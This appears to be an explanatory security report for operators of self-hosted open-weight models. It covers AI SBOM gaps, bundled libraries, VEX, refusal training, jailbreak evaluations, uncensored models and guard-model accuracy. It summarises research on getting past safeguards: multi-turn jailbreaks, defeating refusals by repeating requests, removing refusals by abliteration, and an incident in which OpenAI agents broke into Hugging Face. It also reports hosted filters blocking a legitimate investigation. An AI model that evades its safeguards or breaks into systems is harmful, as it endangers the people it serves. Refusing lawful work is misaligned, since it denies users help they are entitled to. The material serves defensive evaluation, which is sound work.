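score = (sum of weight × fields present ÷ fields in category) × deduction factor

The average score was 54.31, and all of the scores were between 46.6 and 68.7.

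| Category | Weight | Average share present |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.0% |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.8% |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% |
| External links | 10 | 68.0% |

The documentation is worse than an average of 54 suggests. The generator can supply all the required fields (the format's name and version, a serial number and the SBOM's version), so every SBOM gets 20 points without containing any information about the model.

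The individual fields show more clearly what was missing:

| Field | Share of SBOMs |
|---|---|
| Name, version and PURL | 100% |
| Description of any kind | 99.99% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 9.8% |
| Intended use | 0% |
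| Ethical considerations | 0% |

Almost every SBOM had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholder text. A tool that checks only whether the field is filled would count the placeholders too.

The zeros are harder to believe because developers commonly use model cards to explain what a model is for, so at least some of the 97,940 should have contained this information. The generator probably failed to extract it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's method may affect which fields appear. Their results therefore reflect gaps in both the developers' documentation and the generator, and a better generator might produce fuller SBOMs from the same models.

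Documentation varies between developers. Technical limitations were mentioned in 49% of SBOMs for models with both a paper and a named dataset, compared with 7% for models with neither.

The fields in the study don't include a hash of the weights or the name of the parent model, so the results don't show how often an operator could get these two elements, the most useful in the G7 list. A high score also isn't evidence that a model is safe, because the uploader supplies the information and an attacker can fill in a model card as thoroughly as anyone else.

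### Libraries hidden inside Python packages

An SBOM for ordinary software can also have gaps, some of them hard to notice. Some Python packages include compiled libraries from other projects so that users don't have to install them separately. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) found such libraries in only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular packages on PyPI, but other packages depend on those 1,878, so the libraries affect 28% of PyPI. A tool that lists only Python packages will record the outer package and miss the library inside it.

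vLLM's video flaw shows what this can mean in practice. The bug was in FFmpeg, which vLLM received as part of OpenCV. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) shows that the FFmpeg bug became public on 9 September 2025, almost five months before vLLM's warning. An operator with a perfect SBOM could have used that time to update OpenCV or turn off video. In practice, three things could have gone wrong.

- **The SBOM might not list FFmpeg.** The vulnerable OpenCV contained a 5.1 version of FFmpeg, according to OSV, but an inventory of Python packages would show only OpenCV.
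- **The database might not name a package.** OSV's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists no affected package for the FFmpeg bug, so a search by package name finds nothing there. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) tracks the ffmpeg package that Ubuntu distributes, not copies inside Python packages.
- **The version range might be too broad.** MITRE lists every version before 8.0 as affected. Alexopoulos and colleagues treat 5.1.7 and 7.1.2 as repaired, so a tool that relied on MITRE's range could raise a false alarm about either.

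Once vLLM's developers had published their own warning, an operator could still find the vulnerable vLLM images by searching for vllm. But OSV's record of that warning names only vLLM, so it would not match an image that uses the same old version of OpenCV to decode videos without vLLM.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also found 53 popular Python packages that contained FFmpeg's decoding library. The latest versions of 17 of them had a vulnerable copy, and in three of these the package's Python code could reach the faulty function.

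Many Python developers use a program called auditwheel to copy libraries into their packages, and since September 2025 it has been able to add an SBOM. However, this SBOM lists only libraries that came from a Linux distribution. Of the 53 copies of FFmpeg, 51 had been compiled directly from FFmpeg's source code, so auditwheel would have left them out. An operator who saw the SBOM could easily assume it was complete.

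Some scanners examine compiled files, but the version of the software in those files is hard to identify. Linux distributions often add a security fix to an old version without changing its main version number, and a scanner that doesn't know where the file came from will still report the flaw. In a test of four existing tools on 217 libraries, at most 33% of the flaws reported by any one tool were real.

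PyXSieve, a tool developed by Alexopoulos and colleagues, computes a hash of the parts of a library that packaging leaves unchanged. It looks up this hash in a database of files from Linux distributions to identify the exact release. If there is no match, it calls a function in the library that returns the version. In the same test, PyXSieve raised no false alarms and found 99.5% of the flaws. However, the correct answers for 188 of the 217 libraries came from PyXSieve's own hash matching, which weakens this result. A separate manual check of 97 libraries without a hash match is stronger evidence that the method works, because PyXSieve had identified every version correctly.

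Developers can also add software to an image without a package manager, for example by downloading a program and copying it into place. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a study in which Kawaguchi and colleagues examined more than 3,500 images on Docker Hub. About half contained software installed this way, and common SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of those installations.

### Copied code, unsafe settings and malicious releases

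Copied code is even less visible than a bundled library because it has no file of its own to identify. SGLang's developers adapted a vulnerable file from vLLM, as the ShadowMQ findings showed, but an SBOM for SGLang wouldn't normally mention vLLM. CISA recommends listing borrowed code as if it were a separate copy of the original project. SGLang would then have appeared in a search for vLLM. But usually only the developers who copied the code know to record it, and they would have to do so for every file they borrow.

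Some flaws never reach the databases that scanning tools search. For example, most of the flaws that Zhao and colleagues found in vLLM and SGLang had no CVE identifier when their paper appeared. Databases such as OSV can list flaws under other identifiers, but a scanner can't match a flaw that nobody has recorded, even with a perfect SBOM. An operator who updates regularly may still get the fix.

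An SBOM lists the software present but not how the operator has configured it. Two servers can have identical SBOMs even if one is behind a gateway and the other accepts requests from anyone on the internet with trust_remote_code turned on. CISA allows SBOMs to include configuration files that affect security, but operators usually choose vLLM's settings in the command that starts the container, so an SBOM made from the image won't contain them. Operators also need to keep the start commands and search them for dangerous options.

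A malicious release can look normal in an SBOM. An SBOM for an image with LiteLLM 1.82.8, one of the versions that stole passwords, would have shown the correct package name and a version that was on PyPI. Nothing would have looked wrong until a database listed that version as malicious.

Hashes help detect some attacks of this kind. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2024) describes a tool that compares the hash of each Python package in an SBOM with the one on PyPI. A mismatch can mean that someone altered the package or the SBOM. The official SBOM generator for Python didn't record these hashes at the time, so the tool couldn't check its SBOMs. The comparison would not have caught the LiteLLM attack, because the attackers had uploaded their files to PyPI and the hashes would have matched. Detecting that kind of attack requires evidence about who built the file, such as a provenance attestation.

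### Why different tools give different answers

An SBOM's contents also depend on the tool that generates it. Prado and colleagues ran three widely used generators on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. They compared the results with each project's lockfile, which lists the exact version of every dependency, including indirect ones.

| Generator | Share of JavaScript dependencies found | Share of Rust dependencies found |
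|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |
| cdxgen | 98.7% to 99.9% | 99.3% to 100% |

The low figures may understate how much of the running software Syft and Trivy found, because the lockfiles also list packages that developers use only to write and test a program. A tool may leave these out on purpose. Prado and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from different choices about what to include and how to describe it, rather than from mistakes. They argue that the standards need clearer rules, because a company could otherwise break the law unknowingly by choosing the wrong tool.

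When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. An empty SBOM is a problem whatever its cause, because it doesn't match any known flaws, and a program that checks only for matches would treat the project as safe. Operators should set an alert for SBOMs with no components, or with far fewer than the previous version had.

These tests used source code in JavaScript and Rust, while vLLM is mainly a Python program that operators install as an image. *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python* (2024) found that SBOM tools at the time didn't support many of Python's package managers and often misidentified the dependencies between packages. It suggests letting the package manager produce the SBOM, since it already has a record of what it installed. A finished image should be somewhat easier to examine than source code because the packages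 are already installed.

But tools also disagree about images. *SBOMproof* (2025) found that the choice of SBOM generator and scanner significantly changed the number and type of flaws reported in container images' operating-system packages. Kapelinski and colleagues found similar disagreement between scanners on Docker Hub images.

Operators can't avoid this disagreement, but using the same tool and version each month makes it easier to see whether a change in the number of findings is real. They can also use a second tool to find gaps in the first, and test both on an image that contains a few packages known to be vulnerable, including one inside another package.

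### What VEX adds

A match between a software bill of materials and a vulnerability database shows that a vulnerable component is present, but not whether an attacker can exploit the flaw. A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement addresses this by giving a product's status for a particular flaw in machine-readable form, such as "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation".

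Suppose three of the five vulnerable images in the example serve only text models. The operator can write a VEX statement that CVE-2026-22778 doesn't affect them, and the scanner can then stop reporting it. The supplier of the image couldn't have made this statement because it doesn't know which model the operator will load. If anyone later switches one of those servers to a video model, the scanner will hide a real vulnerability unless the operator withdraws the statement.

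VEX could remove many unnecessary warnings. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 3,831 cases in which a Python package required a version of another package that contained a vulnerable library. They found that the first package's code could reach the vulnerable function in only 312 of them. The other 92% may be harmless, but an analysis that only reads the code may miss some calls, because Python programs can decide while running which function to call.

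The quality of a VEX statement depends on how someone arrived at it. A developer who has studied the code may have good reasons for calling a flaw harmless, but some tools produce these statements automatically. *Vexed by VEX Tools* (2025) compared seven such tools on three collections of container images. One of its measures was the Jaccard index:

similarity = findings that both tools report ÷ all different findings from either tool

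If two tools each report ten flaws and have five in common, they report 15 different flaws, so their similarity is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. The study also used the Tversky index, which can weight the flaws found only by one tool differently from those found only by the other. This is useful when one list is much longer than the other.

The tools agreed little, mainly because they searched different vulnerability databases. Low agreement doesn't show which tool is right, and two tools that use the same database could agree on the same mistake. Still, an operator shouldn't dismiss a serious flaw just because one tool marks it as harmless, and can reasonably ask for the reason behind a "not affected" status.

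### Why an incomplete SBOM is still useful

CISA says SBOMs significantly improve response times, but gives no measurements. The example with forty images suggests why this is likely true. Without stored SBOMs, the operator would have to scan every image after the announcement, which would mean reading 228 gigabytes if each were as large as SUSE's 5.7-gigabyte vLLM image. Searching forty stored text files takes seconds. The time saved could matter a great deal for a flaw like the one in LMDeploy, which someone tried to exploit within hours of its appearance on GitHub's main list.

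An SBOM is much more reliable for finding servers that need a vLLM update than for showing that no server contains a particular video decoder. vLLM is normally a separate Python package with its own name and version, so almost any tool should find it, and the vulnerability records for most of its serious flaws name it directly. The copy of FFmpeg inside OpenCV, however, is easy to miss.

An SBOM remains useful after its image has been deleted. When the LiteLLM attack became known, an operator with a saved SBOM for every image could have searched them for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, including in images no longer running. This would have shown which machines might have had passwords stolen, even though PyPI had already removed the packages.

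An operator should make the SBOM from the finished image and store it under the image's digest. Nvidia's driver and Container Toolkit need a separate list because they are installed on the host. Each model also needs its own list, with its commit and file hashes. The operator can then test these records by choosing an old vulnerability and timing how long it takes to identify every affected server. If it takes a day, the process is too slow for a server that strangers can reach.

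## What safeguards do open-weight models come with, and what is missing?

An SBOM for AI can record which model a server runs, but an operator also needs to know how that model responds to harmful requests. A hosted service can stop such requests in several ways, but only one of them, the model's own training, comes with the weights.

### Refusal training and safety filters

A language model first learns to continue text of all kinds, including harmful text. Most developers then train it further on examples of how an assistant should behave, including some in which the assistant declines dangerous requests. This refusal training changes the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets it. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same billions of numbers as everything else the model has learned, so there is no list of banned topics for an operator to read or edit.

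Safety filters, by contrast, work outside the model. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, for instance, describes the company's moderation service, in which a second model sorts text into categories. A provider that monitors its users for abuse can also ban the people responsible.

Filters, monitoring and bans all depend on controlling access to the model, as the UK government's AI Security Institute explains in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Developers give up that control when they publish the weights:

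| Safeguard | Where it works | What is left after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | All of it, but anyone who has the weights can remove it |
| Safety filters | On the provider's servers | Nothing, unless the operator adds its own |
| Monitoring for abuse | On the provider's servers | Nothing, unless the operator keeps and reads logs |
| Account bans | In the provider's login system | The operator can block its own users, but nobody can block the operator |
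| Repair or withdrawal of a faulty model | At the provider | The developer can publish a better version but can't recall the old one |

In Ubicloud's July 2026 study of hosted models, *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra*, three test prompts never reached Kimi K2.6 because Moonshot, which developed and hosted the model, filtered them out first. On a self-hosted copy, the same prompts would have gone straight to the model.

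Hosted models don't always come with filters, though. Fireworks AI hosts open-weight models for other companies. It applies no guardrails by default and leaves customers to add their own, according to its *Model security*. An organisation that moves from such a host to its own server may not lose any filters.

### What vLLM checks by default

vLLM doesn't screen what prompts or answers say. vLLM's *Online Serving* lists the server's interfaces, which include chat, transcription, translation and document ranking, but no moderation service. An operator can load a guard model, a separate model used as a safety filter, but vLLM treats it like any other model. Another program has to send it each request and act on the result.

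vLLM also ignores the "user" field in chat requests, with which a client can identify the person who is asking. If an internal chat tool sends all its requests through one account, the operator needs records from the tool or the gateway to find out who asked for what.

The default limits in vLLM's security guide protect the server only from overload. A separate project, vLLM Semantic Router, can detect personal data and manipulation attempts in requests before they reach the server, but an operator has to install and configure it.

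The phrase "open-weight models without safety filters" is accurate for an ordinary vLLM server, because nothing outside the model catches the harmful requests it answers. Many released models refuse harmful requests, however, so the phrase is misleading if it suggests that they will answer anything.

### How well refusals held up in 2025

The usual way to test refusal training is to send a model harmful requests, first directly and then as jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around its refusals. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, November 2025) reports such a test of eight open-weight models. Each model received 1,024 single prompts and also held whole conversations with an attacking model, which could start innocently and change tactics after a refusal. A language model judged the results.

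| Model | Successful attacks with one prompt | Successful attacks over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu AI) | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15.3% | 25.9% |

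On average, attacks succeeded 13% of the time with one prompt and 64% over a conversation. The paper describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but its figures show a 1.7-fold to 8.5-fold increase. A test that sends one question at a time can therefore make a chatbot look much safer than it is.

Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's good result to Google's emphasis on safety. Its small size may also have helped. Gemma was by far the smallest model in the test and may have been too weak to follow a long, complicated conversation to a harmful answer. The test also counted failures such as revealing confidential instructions, so the 92.8% for Mistral's model is not the share of conversations in which it gave dangerous help.

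Cisco paid for the study, ran it with its own testing product and recommends buying such products, which is a reason for some caution about the exact percentages. All eight models are also at least a year old now.

### What government institutes found in 2026

In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a newer model, GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is especially relevant to operators because CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers without adding filters.

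GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. It still refused most of them when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of malicious prompts when jailbroken, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Some open-weight models seem to have become harder to jailbreak, though the two evaluations may have used different prompts.

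CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run JavaScript. Each task could take up to 300 messages, and the model never refused. This isn't clearly a failure of its training, because the tasks stated no malicious purpose and security teams do similar work to find out how serious a flaw is. But a criminal who hides that purpose would presumably get the same help.

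In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models. The closed US models ran with their providers' filters on, while GLM-5.2 had none. The comparison fairly reflects what users would face, but it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the filters.

CAISI and the UK AISI then tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to build attacks or break into a simulated company network. In one of ten attempts, it completed all 32 steps of the break-in.

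When AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved reverse engineering a program. AISI got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times. This can work because a model's output is partly random, so the same request may be refused once and answered the next time. A provider that monitors its users could notice someone repeating a refused request. The operator of a self-hosted server could too, but only by keeping and checking logs.

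Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither has a model or a filter to sell. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, and the models it criticises are Chinese. But it also reported GLM-5.2's strengths, and AISI's separate tests produced broadly similar results.

### Fixed tests and persistent attackers

The Ubicloud study from July 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the kind of test. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned it from the security company Superagent. Superagent first used published collections of prompts. An AI agent then looked for each model's weaknesses by inventing attacks and changing them when they failed. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer:

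| Model | Published tests | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.8 | 58.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.6 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.9 | 35.3 |

Kimi and Nemotron appear about as safe as Claude if an operator looks only at the published tests. Developers can train models on published prompts, so a high score may partly reflect that training.

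The second column is much less precise because it is based on only about 60 attacks per model, spread over five areas, one of which is whether a model reports a source document accurately. A single extra success can change the score for one area by about eight points. Superagent also used Claude Opus 4.8, the model with the best scores, to help run the study and write it up. Still, the gap between Claude and every open-weight model is more than 30 points, which is too large to come from one or two lucky attacks.

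Claude ran behind Anthropic's filters, while the open-weight models ran with little or no filtering. Superagent thinks this difference explains most of the gap but didn't test it. Rerunning the open-weight models behind a good filter would do so.

Some open-weight models refused in the final answer but included the forbidden material in their reasoning, the working notes that many models write before answering. An operator that shows or stores this reasoning should treat it as part of the answer. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request but complied in 98% to 100% of cases under attack.

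### The Tech Against Terrorism pilot

Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of technology, funded its own test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Its director describes the results in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026). The team graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism. Each model got one question at a time, with no jailbreak or second attempt.

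The models fully refused 57% of the requests. For another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but then answered it. A test that only checks for a warning at the start of an answer would count these as refusals.

The models complied 17% of the time when a request stated a harmful purpose, and 42% of the time when the same request came from someone who claimed to be a researcher. A model on its own cannot check such a claim, but an operator often can, because it knows which employee is logged in and what that person's job is.

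Refusals also varied by topic. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about planning and avoiding detection. Planning and secrecy have many innocent uses, so it is harder to train a model to refuse only the harmful requests.

About a third of the models' answers gave real help beyond what equivalent web searches had found. The team ran these searches because one objection to such tests is that the information is available online anyway.

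Third parties had altered two of the 27 models to stop them refusing requests. These two complied with 89% and 100% of requests, which lowered the overall refusal rate. If every model received the same number of requests, the other 25 refused about 61%. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest in the pilot, so an open-weight model doesn't necessarily have poor refusal training.

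### How people remove refusals and spread the results

Refusal training is much weaker against people who can change the weights. Hadley cites a 2023 experiment that cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1% for less than $200. Larger models are harder to alter, but people have altered some within days of release. Hadley knows of no major developer that has published a test of how well its open-weight model resists such changes. CAISI tested only what people could achieve through prompts, so it considers its results a lower bound on how easily they could misuse GLM-5.2.

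This matters less for an operator's own users, who can normally send requests but can't change the weights. To change them, they would need access to the model's files or to a path such as /update_weights, which replaces the weights on a running server. The larger concern is people who download a model to misuse it, because they don't need anyone else's server.

Anyone who wants a model that doesn't refuse requests can download one that someone else has already altered. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face for these models, usually called "uncensored" models, and counted 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly in compressed formats that run on cheaper hardware. That is an average of 2.4 copies per original, although a few popular models account for many of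 them. One producer's 192 models led to roughly 1,800 copies, and without that producer the average would be about 1.9.

People published about 89 new originals a month until late 2025, when automation made the alteration easier and the figure rose to about 338.

10a Labs concludes that taking down one repository leaves the model available. If Hugging Face deletes an original, copies remain under other accounts and in other formats. Hugging Face can't remove copies from separate collections such as Ollama's, and people who have already downloaded a model can upload it again.

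But three accounts made 52% of the copies, which gives takedowns a better chance than this suggests. One of the three has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data, along with its 936 copies, 11% of all those in the study. Deleting the busiest copiers' accounts would probably reduce the supply more than deleting originals one by one, at least until others took their place.

10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, and it classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could serve both harmful and legitimate purposes. A language model did much of the sorting, so the totals are estimates. The search relied heavily on keywords and known producers, so it would have missed many altered models whose publishers didn't describe them as uncensored.

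### What else changes when refusals are gone

Publishers of uncensored models often present them as the original model without its refusals. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this claim for abliteration, a common way of removing refusals by editing the weights directly. Fafuła, an independent researcher, compared a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba with abliterated versions made by a single producer.

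Each of the four models received the same information about a company on the Warsaw stock exchange and had to predict whether its share price would rise or fall the following week, a task that involves no dangerous requests. The models made 21,600 decisions in total, covering 60 companies over 18 weeks with five repetitions. The unaltered models never refused, so removing refusals should have made no difference.

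The altered models made more optimistic predictions than the originals. The altered Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often, and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when explaining the weaknesses of their predictions.

Qwen's stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109, while Gemma's fell by 0.008. The fall is tiny, but the difference suggests that an operator can't predict the side effects in one model from those in another.

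The evidence for greater optimism is fairly good because Fafuła predicted it in writing before collecting the data, and it appeared in both models and among large and medium-sized companies. The finding about uncertain words is weaker because Fafuła settled the word list only after the test had run. Both altered models also came from the same producer, so another producer's versions might behave differently.

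The study shows that models with their refusals removed make different decisions, but not that they make worse ones, because none of the models, altered or not, could beat the market. An operator who uses a model to assess loans or rank job applicants would want to know about such a shift, even if nobody asks it for anything dangerous.

### How an operator could install an altered model unawares

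An operator may download an uncensored model by mistake while looking for a smaller version of a well-known one. Developers often publish weights that are too large for the operator's GPUs, and volunteers upload compressed copies. One of the three busiest uploaders of such copies in the 10a Labs study had converted more than 26,000 models, only a small share of them uncensored. An operator who had used several of that account's ordinary models without trouble might not check the next one closely.

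The risk is greater with a merged model, which combines the weights of several others, often to improve its reasoning. 10a Labs found 547 merged models built partly from uncensored ones. Installing other software can also bring in an altered model, since some of the GitHub programs use one by default.

vLLM would load such a model normally, and scanners that look for malicious code would find nothing wrong. Everyday questions would get ordinary answers, and the operator might notice only when the model helped somebody with a request that the original would have refused.

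A lineage record can reveal the problem before that. It should list the model's parent, who changed it and how, for example by compression, further training or merging. The operator can then follow the chain back to the original developer and look for a step that removed refusals. In its analysis of where the models came from, 10a Labs couldn't identify the original model for 777 of 12,360 repositories, about 6%. For the rest, much of the information comes from the uploader, who may have left out a step or lied about it.

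Comparing file hashes with the developer's is less helpful for compressed models, because compression changes the weights and therefore the hash. An operator can avoid this problem by using the developer's own compressed version or by compressing the official weights in-house.

The other files need checking too. Fafuła compared hashes for the weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template of all four models, and found that the altered Gemma came with an outdated chat template. The template garbled the instructions that tell the model how to behave, so Fafuła discarded the first results and repeated the test with the official template. On an operator's server, the same mistake could weaken a chatbot's standing instructions without causing an error.

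A short behavioural test is a useful last check. To check that the models matched their labels, Fafuła sent each one six sensitive requests. The originals refused all or nearly all of them, and the altered versions refused at most 17%. An operator could keep a list of requests that the official model refuses and run it after every change of model. Six requests are enough to detect that refusals have disappeared, but far too few to measure how safe a model is.

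### Lawful work that hosted models block

Organisations have good reasons to use open-weight models despite the missing filters. They can keep data in house, stay on one version of a model and, as AISI notes, adapt it to a particular task. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) criticises current releases but accepts these benefits. Rather than a ban, it asks for more testing and for controls on how people distribute the models.

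A self-hosted model can also do legitimate work that a provider's filters block. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its security team wanted language models to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions, reconstruct the order of events, identify which credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

The team first tried hosted models, identified in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* as Claude Opus and Fable. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face explains that the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also reports that the safeguards blocked tasks related to malware analysis and incident response.

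Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems. The work took hours instead of the usual days. The company says it used Z.ai's official version, so it evidently didn't need an uncensored one. That fits CAISI's results, in which GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests but helped with technical security work that had no stated malicious purpose.

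OpenAI had turned off some safeguards on the attacking models for its test, while the investigators' hosted tools had theirs on. Hugging Face doesn't see this as an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it shared its experience with the providers. Those providers could loosen their filters for investigators whose identity they have checked. But approval might take too long during an attack, and the investigators would still have to send stolen passwords to another company.

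Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and check a capable model before they need it. An operator that already runs vLLM could keep such a model on a separate machine that only the security team can use, and test it on the logs of a past incident. The machine should be separate because an attacker who has taken over the main server could read the investigators' prompts or change the model's answers.

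## How well do safety filters added by the operator work?

Hugging Face's investigators could switch models when a provider's filters blocked their work. An operator that adds filters to its own server must decide how much legitimate work it will block to stop harmful requests. A filter that sounds accurate can easily block many more legitimate requests than harmful ones.

### Where a filter sits and what it returns

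A filter can check a request before it reaches the model, check the answer before it reaches the user, or do both. Blocking a request early saves the GPU time needed to generate an answer. Checking the answer helps when an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful result, as noted in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. A single guard model can check both the request and the answer in one call.

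The gateway is usually the best place to connect a filter. If a chat tool calls the guard model instead, requests from every other program that uses the same vLLM server go unfiltered. A filter in the gateway still misses requests that people send directly to vLLM, for example through /invocations.

Most guard models are fairly small language models trained to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to steal money and a chatbot that declines to help. The guard model labels the request "unsafe", the answer "safe" and the category "Illegal Activity". The operator decides what the gateway does with these labels. It could block the exchange, or let the harmless answer through and log the request.

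Other filters return a score, and the gateway blocks everything above a threshold. An operator can also compute a score from the probability that a guard model gives to the word "unsafe". Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more legitimate requests. Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, describe how Airbnb uses such scores to check whether users' content breaks its rules on pricing. A false alarm blocks the publication of legitimate text, so Airbnb needs to control the balance between false alarms and missed violations.

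### A day with 100,000 requests

Suppose a server receives 100,000 requests a day and 0.1% of them are harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate ones.

| Kind of request | Total | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 99,900 | 1,998 | 97,902 |

The filter misses 10 harmful requests and blocks 1,998 legitimate ones. The share of blocks that are right is:

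90 ÷ (90 + 1,998) = 0.043, or 4.3%

Legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate blocks many legitimate requests. About 22 of every 23 blocked requests are legitimate. An employee who sends 50 requests a day would have one wrongly blocked on a typical day.

Catching 99% of harmful requests instead of 90% would barely improve the share of blocks that are correct, raising it to 4.7%. If the filter still caught 90% but wrongly blocked only 0.1% of legitimate requests instead of 2%, the share would rise to 47%. An operator can also have a larger, slower model recheck whatever the first filter flags. In this example, it would recheck 2,088 requests a day, about 2% of the traffic.

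### Fourteen guard models on 79,331 samples

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guard models, ranging from 110 million to 20 billion parameters, on 79,331 English texts from four existing collections. The texts covered eight kinds of harm, including violence, threats, hate speech and self-harm, and about 55% of them were unsafe.

The paper reports recall, the share of unsafe texts that a model catches, and precision, the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe. Together, these two figures determine how many safe texts each model wrongly flagged:

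| Guard model | Parameters | Unsafe texts caught | Safe texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard (Alibaba) | 4 billion | 84.0% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety (Nvidia) | 8 billion | 77.3% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 73.8% | 33% |
| DuoGuard | 0.5 billion | 63.6% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2 billion | 45.5% | 12% |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 12 billion | 33.3% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 20 billion | 24.9% | 7% |
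| MetaHateBERT | 110 million | 15.8% | 10% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. This ranking favours models that flag many texts. Qwen Guard came first but also flagged nearly half of the safe texts.

Much of the gap between the models comes from how readily each one labels a text unsafe. Qwen Guard has a third label, "controversial", which the researchers counted as unsafe. When they counted it as safe, Qwen Guard caught only 46.8% of the unsafe texts and fell to tenth place, but it flagged only about 7% of the safe ones. At that setting, it flags about as many safe texts as gpt-oss-safeguard and catches nearly twice as many unsafe ones.

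A false-alarm rate of 46% would block some 46,000 legitimate requests a day in the example above, but the rate should be much lower for ordinary traffic. All the safe texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection in which an automatic tool had scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers called a text safe if it scored no more than 0.5, and about four fifths of the safe texts scored above 0.3, so the guard models were mostly judging borderline cases. NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3.5 on three collections of ordinary questions about pictures and documents and found false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 3% and 6%, which would still block from 100 to 6,000 legitimate requests a day.

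The same collection supplied 73% of the unsafe texts, so the overall scores partly measure how well each model agrees with another program about offensive language. The results were quite different on StrongREJECT, a collection of explicitly harmful requests, where gpt-oss-safeguard caught 83% and Qwen Guard 55%, though it had only 154 requests. The researchers also removed texts about cybercrime, weapons, terrorism and fraud, which they classed as risks other than safety, so the ranking is of little use to an operator worried about those subjects.

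### Are larger guard models better?

Harsh and colleagues found almost no relation between model size and recall across 14 models. The correlation was 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With so few models, a value that small could easily be due to chance. They call the relation inverse at one point, but the correlation is slightly positive.

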